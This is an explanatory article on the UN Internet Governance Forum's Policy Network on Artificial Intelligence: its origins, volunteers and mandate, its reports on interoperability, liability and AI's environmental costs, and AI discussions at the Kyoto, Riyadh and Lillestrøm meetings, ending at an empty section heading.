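# The Internet Governance Forum's Work on AI and Its Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence

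## What the Internet Governance Forum is and how it came to set up an AI network

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. Governments, companies, campaign groups, engineers, academics and international organisations all attend, so the UN calls it "multistakeholder". It makes no binding decisions. Since May 2023 the forum has also hosted the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI), an open group whose volunteers write reports on AI policy between the yearly meetings and send comments to UN bodies working on the same subject.

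### A forum for discussion only

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments went to Tunis divided over who should oversee the internet's system of names and addresses. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, ran that system under agreements with the United States government. Several governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over, but the United States refused. In the summit's closing text, the Tunis Agenda, governments left the arrangement in place and asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum where everyone could continue discussing it.

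The governments also set limits on the forum in that text. Under paragraph 77, it has no oversight role, replaces no existing institution and runs as a non-binding process. Paragraph 72 allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate". The AI network's volunteers make many recommendations under this provision, but nobody is obliged to respond to them.

The IGF first met in Athens in the autumn of 2006. According to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025), it has since met twenty times, nineteen with a government as host and once entirely online during the pandemic. The UN General Assembly extended the forum's mandate by ten years in 2015 and, after a further review in 2025, made the forum permanent.

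Three bodies support the forum. The Secretariat, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs administers, handles daily work such as publishing documents, running the mailing lists and hiring consultants. A Leadership Panel, whose members the Secretary-General appoints, has worked on the forum's strategy since 2022. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which plans the annual programme, matters most for the AI network. The Secretary-General also appoints the MAG's members. For 2026 there are 40, including 18 new ones, and they serve in a personal capacity, as Media Rights Agenda reported in *UN Secretary-General Renews 2026 Internet Governance Forum Multistakeholder Advisory Group Membership*. The MAG chooses the meeting's themes and approves the policy work between meetings. The Secretariat went over these tasks with the members in the spring of 2026.

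### Sessions, Messages and working groups

An annual meeting consists mostly of separate sessions. For the meeting in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, the IGF (2026) published a schedule of 359 sessions in 14 rooms, and APC (2026), an international network of digital-rights groups, put the expected attendance at over 9,000 people from more than 165 countries. Members of the public propose workshops and the MAG scores them. In July 2026, MAG members discussed whether to raise the weight of a proposal's topic from 20% to 25% of the score, according to the notes of their meeting (IGF, 2026). A workshop on AI, as one of so many sessions, is therefore evidence of little more than that somebody wanted to hold it and the MAG liked the proposal.

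After each meeting, the Secretariat publishes the IGF Messages, a summary of points raised in the sessions. Diplomats do not negotiate the Messages line by line as they would a UN resolution, so a point can appear there whether or not any government agreed with it. The request that led to the AI network appeared in the Messages.

The IGF calls its work between annual meetings "intersessional work". A policy network is a working group on one subject. The MAG approves it for a year at a time, and the Secretariat provides a consultant. Its members hold online meetings and consultations and usually end the year with a written report. Until 2026 the MAG also approved best practice forums, which collected practical experience on a subject. These have now merged into the policy networks, according to DotAsia's *Words to Action the Road to IGF 2026* (2026).

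Dynamic coalitions are more independent of the MAG. People who care about one issue form a coalition themselves and run it for several years without repeatedly asking the MAG for a new mandate. In October 2025, the coalitions' coordination group proposed that two of their volunteers attend MAG meetings as liaisons, which the IGF described as an effort to integrate the coalitions better. More than 180 national, regional and youth forums also operate independently under the IGF's name.

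### AI at the forum before 2023

Earlier discussions of AI at the IGF grew largely out of older internet questions. *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023), the first report of the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, lists topics from these discussions, including social media platforms' use of AI to moderate content, the risk of manipulation and disinformation, and the need for openness about how algorithmic systems work. It also lists a broader topic, the principles (human rights, the rule of law, democratic values) that should guide AI governance. These discussions had no standing group to carry a point from one year's meeting to the next.

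Meanwhile, the UN's leadership had started to treat AI as a separate subject. In his 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, Secretary-General António Guterres pointed to a gap in international coordination on AI and the narrow range of countries taking part. He then proposed a Global Digital Compact, an agreement among member states on digital cooperation that would cover AI. When the IGF met in Addis Ababa in 2022, it included AI in a main session titled "Addressing Advanced Technologies, including Artificial Intelligence".

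### From Addis Ababa to the launch

According to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's work plan for 2025, the idea of a network came out of that session. The Secretariat wrote in the Addis Ababa Messages that a policy network on AI "could be considered for the upcoming work streams", and gave its purpose as reviewing how different AI principles were being put into practice, "with appropriate tools and metrics".

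This request was a suggestion in an unnegotiated summary, though the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence wrote in 2025 that the Messages had "called for" its establishment. The job it described was narrow and rather technical. By 2022 governments, companies and international bodies had published many statements of AI principles, and a group that measured whether anyone followed them would have had a clear task. The network took on something wider and looser. Its volunteers set out to bring together the IGF community's knowledge, draw attention to AI policies from the Global South (the lower-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America), and write recommendations. They described their first report as a way to start a conversation and said it was not a comprehensive assessment.

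Other passages of the Addis Ababa Messages fit the later work better. Participants had said that global AI standards needed the Global South's participation, that AI should protect the environment by design, and that the rights of historically marginalised groups had to be upheld as decisions became automated. The network's three topics for 2023 were the interoperability of AI governance (whether rules from different countries and bodies can work together without being identical), gender and race, and the environment. The volunteers reported that they chose these through open brainstorming and several rounds of comments, so the overlap may just reflect the same people caring about the same things.

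The proposal for a policy network on AI dates from February 2023, and the volunteers later credited it to the MAG. The network started work in May with a work plan and brought a finished report to the annual meeting in Kyoto in October. It therefore had about five months to choose topics, gather material, draft the report, consult the wider IGF community and edit.

### The terms on which it works

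Anyone can join the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) by subscribing to a mailing list and registering for the online meetings. The IGF also invites volunteers to help with research, analysis and drafting. A Multistakeholder Working Group of experts within the membership steers the work and turns the discussion into reports. Facilitators from the MAG lead the network. Amrita Choudhury, of the Internet Society's Delhi chapter, and Audace Niyonkuru, who heads the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, held the role in 2023. Niyonkuru has kept it since and shares it in 2026 with Rajendra Pratap Gupta, chair of the Digital First Foundation.

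The 2023 report lists 38 authors. Many come from universities and civil-society organisations, and a good number are from Africa, Asia and Latin America, as the network intended. Four worked at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that has its own AI principles, and three at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Three more came from public authorities in Italy, Switzerland and the Bahamas. The Chinese AI company SenseTime and the security firm Kaspersky had one author each. None came from the leading American AI developers. Because the network is open to anyone, its membership depends on who has the time and a reason to join. Its volunteers seem aware of this, and in 2025 they recommended publishing data each year on who contributes, so that no region or interest group could dominate unnoticed.

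Money is the tighter constraint. The network has a one-year mandate and no dedicated budget for carrying out actions. In a footnote to its 2025 brief, it said that publishing recommendations is its way of making the case for resources or permanent status. The volunteers did so in that brief, asking the IGF to turn the network into a permanent, year-round AI policy track with "consistent resources". They were writing partly for the people who decide whether the network continues, which may affect how the network describes its own importance.

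The network has some paid help. Maikki Sipinen, a consultant to the Secretariat, edited its 2023 and 2025 reports. In 2026, the policy networks' substantive work had to wait until the Secretariat had recruited its consultants, which showed how much the networks depend on them.

### The record so far, and the 2026 cycle

The MAG renewed the network's mandate for 2024 and again for 2025. In the table, "submissions" are written comments that the network sent to UN consultations. The General Assembly established two of the bodies concerned in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings for governments and others.

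| Year | Topics | Report | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Interoperability of AI governance; gender and race; the environment | *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (October, for the Kyoto meeting) | None listed |
| 2024 | Liability; interoperability; environmental sustainability; labour | *The AI Governance We Want* (December, for the Riyadh meeting) | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (March); Global Digital Compact (August) |
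| 2025 | The role of the IGF and of the network itself in AI governance | *Lessons, Impact on Global AI Governance, and Multistakeholder Vision for 2026 and Beyond* (November, five months after the Lillestrøm meeting) | Plans for the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (early in the year); 2025 review of the World Summit (October) |
| 2026 | Provisional in July: the network's part in making AI governance more inclusive | Output document planned | Global Dialogue (May) |

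After two years of writing about AI policy, the volunteers wrote about their own network in 2025. They did so because the IGF's mandate was up for renewal that year and member states were working out how to carry out the Global Digital Compact. The MAG endorsed the plan. The volunteers gathered views through a webinar, a session at the annual meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, and an anonymous online survey that ran from June to September.

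Although the forum became permanent at the end of that review, the network again had to compete for a place in the IGF's yearly programme of intersessional work. The IGF invited proposals for 2026 and received more than 60. According to the notes of a MAG meeting on 3 June, the Secretariat advised that "only four activities can realistically be supported" and suggested one each on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure (IGF, 2026). The MAG approved those four later that month (IGF, 2026). AI kept its place despite the limit, which suggests that the forum ranks the subject highly, though the limit itself was set by what the Secretariat could staff.

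At its meeting in Nairobi on 24–26 June, the MAG named Gupta and Niyonkuru as the network's co-facilitators. The meeting also raised the recurring question of how far an internet forum should go into AI. The Kenyan hosts had proposed "Governing the Future of Intelligence" as the theme of the December meeting. According to the IGF (2026), participants liked the ambition but wanted wording that kept the focus on internet governance. The MAG favoured "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", which became the theme with "Our Shared Responsibility" added.

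In July the network's page still listed the 2026 cycle as "launching soon". The cycle's provisional focus, the network's role in "a more inclusive multistakeholder approach to global AI governance", is almost word for word a question the volunteers asked people in 2025. The volunteers had already sent their comments to the Global Dialogue in May, a month before the MAG approved the new mandate, so some of the group evidently keeps working between mandates. As of 8 July, the Secretariat planned for consultants to start on 1 August and for substantive work to begin in early August. That would give the volunteers a little over four months before the Nairobi meeting, slightly less than they had in their first year.

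## What the Policy Network's reports say about interoperability, liability and the environment

Volunteers in the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence wrote its two main policy reports, in 2023 and 2024, in much the same way. For the first, they split into three sub-groups, one per topic. They did desk research, heard invited experts on monthly calls, drafted their chapters together and sent the draft to the wider IGF community for comment. In April 2024 they formed four sub-groups and gave themselves more time. Each sub-group had a discussion paper ready by October. Members commented in writing and at two online workshops, and Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024) published the second report that December.

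A process like this can show what a mixed group of people was willing to sign. Twenty people wrote the liability chapter, including some from Pakistan's IT ministry, an association of app developers, the engineering standards body IEEE and a teenagers' coalition. Their agreement that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause is mildly informative, but it did not commit their employers, and no sub-group tested whether its proposals would work. The groups were also small. Eight people wrote the environment chapter, and one South African consultant appears in all four author lists.

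Open comment also did not reliably catch errors. The October draft of the environment chapter, the Internet Governance Forum's *Environmental Sustainability and the Generative AI Value Chain* (2024), cites a 2019 study for the claim that training "a large natural language model like GPT-3" could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. The study predates GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and its estimate was for an automated search through many model designs, which takes far more computing than a single training run. The sentence remained in the final report after the comment round.

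### Interoperability

Engineers usually call two systems interoperable if they can exchange data. The 2023 volunteers wanted to apply the word to rules, and found that others already used it in different ways. The OECD uses it for privacy laws that work together well enough for personal data to cross borders safely. A Chinese white paper from 2018 uses it for standard interfaces between AI products. The volunteers wrote a definition of their own with three parts:

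- the tools, measures and mechanisms that guide how people develop AI
- the interactions among governments, companies, civil society and engineers
- agreed ways to communicate and cooperate

They were open about where this came from. It "is not based on a systematic survey", they wrote, but on consensus within their group.

The definition is so broad that, under its second and third parts, almost any well-run international meeting on AI contributes to interoperability. The volunteers gave no test for whether two countries' rules are interoperable. The OECD's narrower definition does allow a test: whether a company can lawfully send the data abroad with its protection intact.

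Their eight recommendations are similarly general. The first, probably the most useful, is that countries agree on which problems need a global answer, starting with harms already observed in practice. The volunteers also called for closer cooperation between lawmakers, more training, funding for research into safer and more reliable AI, and regional initiatives that move at different speeds but stay in contact. They wanted somebody to monitor progress. They welcomed companies' expertise but warned against letting companies dominate the writing or enforcement of rules. Their last recommendation was to strengthen the IGF and the network itself.

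Yik Chan Chin of Beijing Normal University and Sergio Mayo of the Aragon Institute of Technology led the interoperability work in both years. In 2024 their sub-group said it was keeping the earlier definition, but it described interoperability more concretely, as laws, policies and standards that work together in "legal, semantic and technical layers". The semantic layer concerns whether people in different places mean the same thing by a term such as "high risk". The sub-group then looked for gaps in law, technical standards and data.

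The main legal problem is that countries enforce shared principles, such as fairness and transparency, differently. The EU's AI Act is binding, while most other frameworks are voluntary. Countries have also begun to sort AI systems into different risk categories, so a company may face strict duties in one market and hardly any in another. The sub-group found more specific measures in 2024 than before, but most frameworks still gave few details on how cooperation would work.

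The technical gaps come from uneven adoption of standards, and poorer countries often lack the infrastructure to meet standards written elsewhere. Data is perhaps the hardest of the three. Many countries in the Global South have no comprehensive data protection law, so their data may not qualify for exchange with countries that do. Small companies struggle to afford compliance. Governments also restrict data for security reasons, as the United States did in 2024 when it limited access to Americans' bulk personal data by countries it considered a threat.

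The sub-group seems to have held two views on how closely countries' rules need to match. It listed the lack of a comprehensive global framework as a gap and recommended a single international scheme for classifying AI risks. Yet it also observed that AI is unlike railways, where trains can't run unless the tracks have the same gauge. China and the United States could use different methods of risk management, and both could work. On this view, countries mostly need to translate between their rules. The sub-group's best example is a joint exercise in which Singapore and the United States mapped Singapore's AI Verify testing framework against the American risk management framework, so that a company following one can see how much of the other it already meets.

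The second view fits this evidence better, since the two governments needed no global framework to do it. But both governments' frameworks are voluntary, and a mapping alone would not satisfy a regulator who enforces a binding law. The regulator would also have to accept tests done abroad, a kind of mutual recognition that the sub-group recommended. The sub-group also warned countries against making their rules compatible by settling on the weakest protection of human rights.

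The sub-group also proposed shared test environments, where developers could try a system under several countries' rules before release, and an international pool of anonymised data for research, for example in health care. It did not settle who would run or pay for either. Much of its list lacks detail, which is also its criticism of other frameworks.

### Liability

Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm. The 2024 sub-group chose the subject because it thought audits would struggle to keep up with AI. Auditors check for kinds of harm listed in advance, but a court can award compensation for a harm that nobody foresaw. The prospect of paying should also make companies more careful. The sub-group's volunteers credited liability with encouraging seatbelts, airbags, allergen labels and better warnings on medicines.

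They left criminal law aside because their countries' systems differ so much, and focused on two kinds of claim. In a product liability case, the victim generally has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm. In most other civil cases, the victim must also prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

AI makes both harder to prove. One of the sub-group's examples is a diagnostic system that misses a treatable condition because of biases in its training data. Suppose that a data company supplied scans mostly from one population, a developer trained the system on them, and a hospital used it on patients from another population. The hospital can say that its doctors relied on a tool they could not inspect. The developer can say that the system did well in tests and that the hospital used it on the wrong patients. The data company can say that its scans were accurate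 and that it never promised they represented everyone. Each may be partly right, because the harm came from the combination of what all three did.

The patient needs to know how the system reached its result, which even the developer may be unable to explain fully. If the three organisations are in three countries, the patient also has to work out which country's law applies and how to get records from a company abroad. Many such products are also built on another company's foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model.

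The sub-group suggested that a "chain of responsibility" might help, but it used the phrase in two senses. In its general discussion, the phrase means placing a heavier burden on the companies at the start of the chain, such as the makers of foundation models. In its passage on Australia, it means that each company must make sure the next one can meet safety standards. The sub-group took the second sense from Australia's law on heavy vehicles.

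The difference matters to the patient because it affects who would be liable. A heavier burden at the start of the chain would tend to put liability on the developer or its suppliers, even if the hospital had been careless. A duty to check the next company would expose the data company to liability if it never asked what the developer was building, and the developer if it never asked whom the hospital would treat. It is less clear what the hospital would have to do, since it comes last and has no next company to check.

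Trucking is also an easier case than AI, because a freight company can find out who loads and drives its trucks. The maker of a foundation model may have thousands of business customers, and if it releases the model for download, it may not know who they are. The legal duty is also somewhat different, since the Australian law requires each party to make its own transport activities safe, as far as is reasonably practicable, rather than to vet the next company. The sub-group recommended only that the idea be investigated, which seems about right at this early stage.

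Friedman Levy and colleagues also reported three more specific options from the European Parliament's research service. Courts could presume that everyone in the chain is equally liable, treat small companies more leniently, or place more of the burden on powerful companies earlier in the chain. With equal liability, the patient would not have to argue about who did what, but a careful hospital would pay as much as a careless developer. Leniency towards small companies could leave the patient without full compensation if the developer is a start-up. A Brazilian draft bill instead made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault, each to the extent of its part in the damage. For other systems, it presumed fault and left the company to disprove it.

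The sub-group's firmest proposal was to write industry standards, such as those of IEEE and the international standards body ISO, into liability law. A company that followed them could use this as evidence of reasonable care, and one that ignored them would face a greater legal risk. This would give judges guidance and companies a reason to adopt standards that are now voluntary. But the volunteers valued liability because it can reach harms that nobody listed in advance, and a standard is largely a list made in advance. If following it became a complete defence, an injured patient could lose whenever the standard did not anticipate the problem. It would be safer to treat compliance as one piece of evidence. Companies also help to write many of these standards, so the proposal would give them some influence over the test that courts apply to them.

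The third idea was a global task force to draft common principles. The volunteers worried that companies would otherwise base themselves wherever the law was most lenient, and that people in poorer countries would bear the harm. They cited the international conventions on nuclear accidents and air travel as models. Those are binding treaties about industries with fairly few operators, where it is usually clear which reactor or airline was involved. The sub-group named nobody to convene or fund the task force. Its survey of 15 countries and regions also suggests that there is not yet much law to harmonise, since outside the EU and Brazil it found mostly early discussion or older laws that might be stretched to cover AI. The survey's quality varies. Its entry on Iran suggests that "anyone" in the civil liability law could include "any AI machines", which would seem to make the machine responsible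 instead of its maker.

The EU has since withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was still awaiting agreement when the volunteers wrote. The directive would have helped victims in negligence cases by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission announced the planned withdrawal in February 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year.

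The EU's revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. It treats software as a product, eases the burden of proof and covers psychological harm and lost data. A European patient with a missed diagnosis should therefore have a stronger claim against the software's developer. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system gains much less, because the directive does not cover discrimination as such. The sub-group had looked to Europe as the most advanced example, so its case for a common approach is harder to make now that the EU has failed to agree on one for its own members.

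### The environment

Shamira Ahmed of the Data Economy Policy Hub in South Africa led the environment work in 2023 and co-led it in 2024, when its emphasis changed. The 2023 chapter is mostly about what AI could do for the environment. In one of the chapter's two case studies, researchers applied machine learning to household survey data from southern Malawi to predict who would run short of food, so that aid could go to the most vulnerable. A household's location and its own account of its welfare were the best predictors. The chapter concludes that such tools need good local data, and warns that AI-assisted farming could favour large single-crop farms and tie small farmers to bad contracts with technology companies.

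The second case is weaker. It concerns two Indian government apps: India Quake, which sends earthquake alerts, and Sagar Vani, which sends weather and sea warnings. The volunteers explained at length how the messages reach people but said very little about what the AI does. Earthquakes are also an odd subject for a case study on climate disasters. The volunteers wrote that the projects in the chapter had "made a significant impact" but gave no figures for lives saved or aid better directed.

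The 2023 chapter mentions AI's energy use and recommends compulsory reporting of it. In 2024 the sub-group made this its main subject and examined each stage of the supply chain for generative AI, which produces text and images.

| Stage | Environmental costs the volunteers describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Mining, toxic chemicals and discarded equipment; making one high-performance graphics chip can emit over 200 kg of carbon dioxide |
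| Cloud platforms | Electricity and cooling water for data centres, which use about 20% of the electricity in some regions |
| Foundation models | Energy for training, and then for every answer the model gives |
| Model hubs, which store models for others to use | Energy for storage, updates and new versions |
| Applications and services | Computing for chatbots and other tools that respond in real time |

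The figures become scarcer further down the table, and the volunteers blamed this partly on developers, who did not publish detailed emissions data for their latest models. One outside study that they summarised used better data to estimate that a service running the image generator Stable Diffusion emitted the equivalent of 360 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, counting training, everyday use, networks and users' own devices.

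The sub-group proposed that governments and international organisations agree on standard metrics for total carbon emissions, energy per unit of output, electronic waste, water and mineral use, and social and economic effects. Officials could use these to build indicators such as emissions per query or the share of renewable energy at each stage. The proposal is sensible, but the sub-group's own method does not fit it well. The sub-group analysed a "value chain", which shows who does what and who profits, and acknowledged that this approach has no standard method and makes studies hard to compare. The image-generator study used life cycle assessment, which follows a product from raw materials to disposal under international standards. The volunteers thought it would be best to combine the two approaches.

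The metric officials choose also matters. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency findings reported by Enlit World in April 2026. In November the agency projected that this would reach 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, Asianet Newsable reported. Energy per query could fall every year while total use still doubled. The volunteers found a similar pattern at Google, whose emissions were 48% higher in 2023 than in 2019 although it had bought more low-carbon energy. Their criticism of policies based only on efficiency therefore holds up well, and total consumption should come first among their metrics.

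Their other main remedy was a "circular economy", in which companies reuse and recycle equipment and buy recycled or responsibly mined materials. *The AI governance we want, call to action* (Joshi, 2025) lists this among the main themes of the environmental work, which participants discussed at the Riyadh meeting in December 2024. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste from all sources in 2022, and officially collected and recycled only 22% of it. Reuse would reduce mining and waste, but it would do little to cut the electricity that data centres use, and keeping older, less efficient chips in service could increase it.

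### Discrimination, work and severe risks

The 2023 chapter on gender and race describes facial analysis systems that misjudged the gender of Black women 35% of the time and of white men 1% of the time. The volunteers wanted regular audits and compulsory assessments of such effects. In 2024 the labour sub-group recommended that workers and unions help design the AI systems they will have to use, and that joint committees with equal numbers of workers and managers oversee those systems.

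The reports contain much less about severe risks from advanced AI. In 2023 the volunteers wrote that the world should avoid an "out-of-control race" in developing and governing AI, but did not elaborate. They also noted that the UN Secretary-General had supported proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024 the liability sub-group mentioned failures in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and disinformation campaigns that could destabilise democracies. The interoperability sub-group welcomed a new international network of government AI safety institutes. But the 2023 report and the 2024 chapters on liability and the environment contain no analysis of how people might lose control of an advanced AI system, or of how such a system might help someone make a biological weapon.

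The environment chapter uses the term "existential risks" in connection with surveillance, privacy violations, inequality and discrimination, whereas most writers on AI use it for threats to humanity's survival. The Internet Governance Forum's October draft called for action to "mitigate the existential risks" of generative AI. One remedy it proposed was "integrated thematic and topic modelling analysis", a technique for surveying research papers. The December version dropped the call to mitigate existential risks but still proposed the analysis.

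The liability chapter cites a legal paper by Gabriel Weil on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, but only to support the general point that liability adapts to new harms. It also describes how the nuclear industry combines private liability with state guarantees and pooled funds. These arrangements exist largely because one accident could cost more than any operator can pay. An AI disaster could too, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has less reason to fear larger damages. The chapter does not address this problem, which bears directly on its claim that liability makes companies careful.

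## AI at the annual meetings and in the dynamic coalitions

Far more people discuss AI at the IGF's annual meetings than help to write the policy network's reports, but the records of those discussions are harder to interpret. The main record is the IGF Messages. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Draft IGF 2023 Summary* (2023), session organisers choose the key takeaways, the Secretariat compiles a draft from them, and the community can comment before the final version is published. In Kyoto, organisers had to submit the takeaways on a reporting form within two hours of the session's end.

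A Message therefore shows that the organisers thought a point worth passing on, but not how many people in the room agreed, and it rarely names the speaker. One Message from Riyadh, which appears in CircleID's *IGF 2024 in Riyadh*, begins: "Governance of AI is not a 'nice to have'." Ivana Bartoletti, who leads AI governance at the Indian technology company Wipro, used the same words in her speech at the meeting's opening, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Summary* (2024). Someone who read only the Messages could easily mistake one executive's remark for the view of the meeting.

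Some wording in the Kyoto Messages predates the discussion. In their advance description of Kyoto's main AI session, included in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the organisers wanted "the right institutions in place" to turn common principles on AI into binding standards and regulations. The Messages' chapter on cybersecurity contains almost the same sentence, with "emerging technologies" in place of AI.

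Fuller records exist, but they also need to be read with care. The captions of the Kyoto opening session, in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023), carry a warning that they are not an authoritative record. In 2025 the forum introduced AI-generated session reports. Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier machine-generated report, covers the network's Kyoto session and lists the speakers as "Speaker 1, Affiliation 1" and "Speaker 2, Affiliation 2".

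### Kyoto, October 2023

"AI and Emerging Technologies" was one of eight themes at the 2023 meeting in Kyoto, which was titled "The Internet We Want – Empowering All People". ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the Japanese hosts had their own AI initiative to promote. As president of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, Japan had started the Hiroshima AI Process that spring to agree on rules for companies that develop advanced AI. eTrade for all's *IGF 2023* (2023) reported that the G7 decided in September to write an international code of conduct.

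The G7's Hiroshima AI Process was the main topic of the high-level session on AI on 9 October, where Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave a keynote speech. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), participants supported the process. This is weak evidence of what the wider meeting thought, since the Japanese government co-organised the session. The changes participants suggested are more informative. They wanted the process to involve countries outside the G7 and more private companies. They also wanted the guidelines for AI developers to clarify who is responsible for what, address the trade-off between security and openness, and promote transparency. The G7 published its code of conduct for AI developers three weeks later.

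The participants also worried that only a few countries and companies were developing large language models, and they considered open-source models an effective remedy. Meta had released its Llama 2 model for download that July, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was on the panel with officials from Brazil and Indonesia. The summary does not attribute the point, so it could have come from a company that stood to gain or from governments that wanted access to the technology.

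The main AI session followed the next day. The speakers were Seth Center of the US State Department, James Hairston of OpenAI, Clara Neppel of the engineering body IEEE, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, and Thobekile Matimbe of Paradigm Initiative, a digital-rights organisation. The organisers had asked them whether the IGF could be the intermediary that creates a global framework for AI and equips the organisations that would monitor and enforce it. The organisers also argued in the session description that a binding agreement would protect rights better.

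The session report draws three general conclusions: AI governance should include more people, technical standards and certification are useful, and rules have to adapt as the technology changes. Its most specific call to action was for companies to train their own staff to understand AI's risks and benefits. The report doesn't answer the session's question or mention a binding agreement. The speakers may have disagreed about these points, or 90 minutes may have been too short.

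The AI chapter of the Kyoto Messages, in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Annual Meeting Summary Report* (2023), contains fifteen points. The Secretariat wrote that there had been considerable progress on global AI principles, including through the Hiroshima process, and that the next step was to put them into practice. It also called for someone to track whether governments carry out the AI policies they have already agreed. The Addis Ababa Messages had proposed a similar job for a policy network a year earlier.

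The Messages are firmer on regulation than the report of the main session. They treat standards and codes of conduct as important but regulation as "also necessary". They call for AI-generated content to be labelled and for faster work on tools that detect it, and they warn about deepfakes during elections. They also caution against getting carried away with AI's future promise.

More than 70 members of parliament from 38 countries took part in a separate track and issued a statement in their own name, which makes it better evidence of a shared view than the Messages. They welcomed the EU's work on its AI Act, then still a draft, and wanted human control in the design and use of AI. They supported "regulatory sandboxes", in which lawmakers can test rules on a small scale, and warned that AI would widen digital divides where local data was lacking.

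### Riyadh, December 2024

None of the Riyadh meeting's four themes named AI. The closest was "Harnessing innovation and balancing risks in digital space". The Internet Governance Forum's *Riyadh IGF Messages* (2024) follow the same four themes, so AI lost the separate chapter it had in Kyoto, but it was hardly less prominent. CircleID counted more than 30 sessions on AI, on subjects from biometrics and health care to weapons, and found that more than a dozen of the 57 Messages dealt with it.

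At the opening, Saudi Arabia, the host, presented a "Riyadh Declaration" on AI, which it described as a call for inclusive, innovative and impactful AI. It was the Saudi government's own declaration, which IGF participants did not negotiate. Abdullah Alswaha, the communications minister, spoke mostly about unequal access to algorithms, data and computing power. He put the world's shortage of computing capacity at about 63 gigawatts and said only a few countries could fill it. The high-level session on AI dealt with whether people can understand how an AI system reaches its results.

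The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence presented its 2024 report at its session on 17 December. In its account of the network's year, the Internet Governance Forum restated the report's main recommendations and noted that people had discussed them, but did not record what anyone argued. It is therefore unclear whether the volunteers persuaded their audience.

Young people and parliamentarians left more detailed records. Participants in the youth summit, which was about AI in education, wanted tools that reduce teachers' marking, work in many languages and protect pupils' data, and they wanted young people to help design them. The parliamentarians, more than 90 from over 35 countries, wrote that AI is "too important not to regulate" and too important to regulate badly. They urged parliaments to press their governments to seek consensus at the UN on an international framework for AI.

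The parliamentary work also had an effect outside the meeting. Early in 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, held three workshops on AI with UNESCO and the IGF Secretariat. According to the IGF, they informed a resolution on AI, democracy and human rights that the union adopted that October. This is plausible because the union itself organised the workshops, but that also makes it hard to tell how much the IGF added.

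### Lillestrøm, June 2025

Norway's meeting also had four themes without AI in their names, but AI came up in all of them. The Internet Governance Forum's *Lillestrøm IGF Messages* (2025) list nineteen points under five headings that mention AI. The high-level session was about AI and the future of work. The related Messages call for investment in digital skills, especially for women, young people and informal workers, and for education that teaches people when to question an AI system.

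The most developed argument concerns content moderation. Social media platforms have begun to use large language models to decide which posts to remove. Most adapt one of a few foundation models instead of building their own. If a developer's training leads a model to misclassify a dialect as abusive, for instance, the same mistake can affect many platforms at once, and users who move to a competitor may not escape it. The Messages recommend more transparency about how these systems work and a role for users and civil society when companies first design them.

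The Messages call on governments to require developers to measure and report the energy and water their AI systems use and the emissions they produce. The network's volunteers had recommended much the same in 2024. Their report may have had some influence on the Messages, but many other people were making the proposal by then. Another Message repeats a call by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross for states to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026.

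Some of the points seem to conflict. One is a warning that the AI gap between rich and poor countries is widening, while another is that small states and start-ups can stay competitive by using open-source tools and specialist knowledge. Both could be true in different markets. They probably came from different sessions, so nobody had to reconcile them.

The Messages also return to the gap between principles and practice. One, on AI in journalism, welcomes declarations on ethical AI but calls for someone to monitor whether people follow them. Participants had made similar requests in Addis Ababa and Kyoto. The network might have done this monitoring, but its Lillestrøm session was about the IGF's future role in AI.

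Severe risks from advanced AI are nearly absent from the meetings' messages, as they are from the network's reports. Apart from the passage on weapons, neither the AI chapter of the Kyoto Messages nor the Lillestrøm Messages discusses how people might lose control of an AI system or how such a system might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Participants concentrated on exclusion, discrimination, disinformation and jobs.

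It is hard to tell whether AI's share of the programme grew over the three years, because the official summaries count sessions by format (workshops, lightning talks and so on), not by subject. CircleID's figure would make AI about a tenth of Riyadh's 307 sessions, but there is no comparable count for the other two meetings. The number of themes is misleading, since AI had its own theme only in 2023. The agendas of national and regional IGFs are a somewhat better guide. Their most common subject in 2023 was access and inclusion. In 2024 it was digital transformation, closely linked with new technologies, and many meetings prioritised AI.

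### Dynamic coalitions

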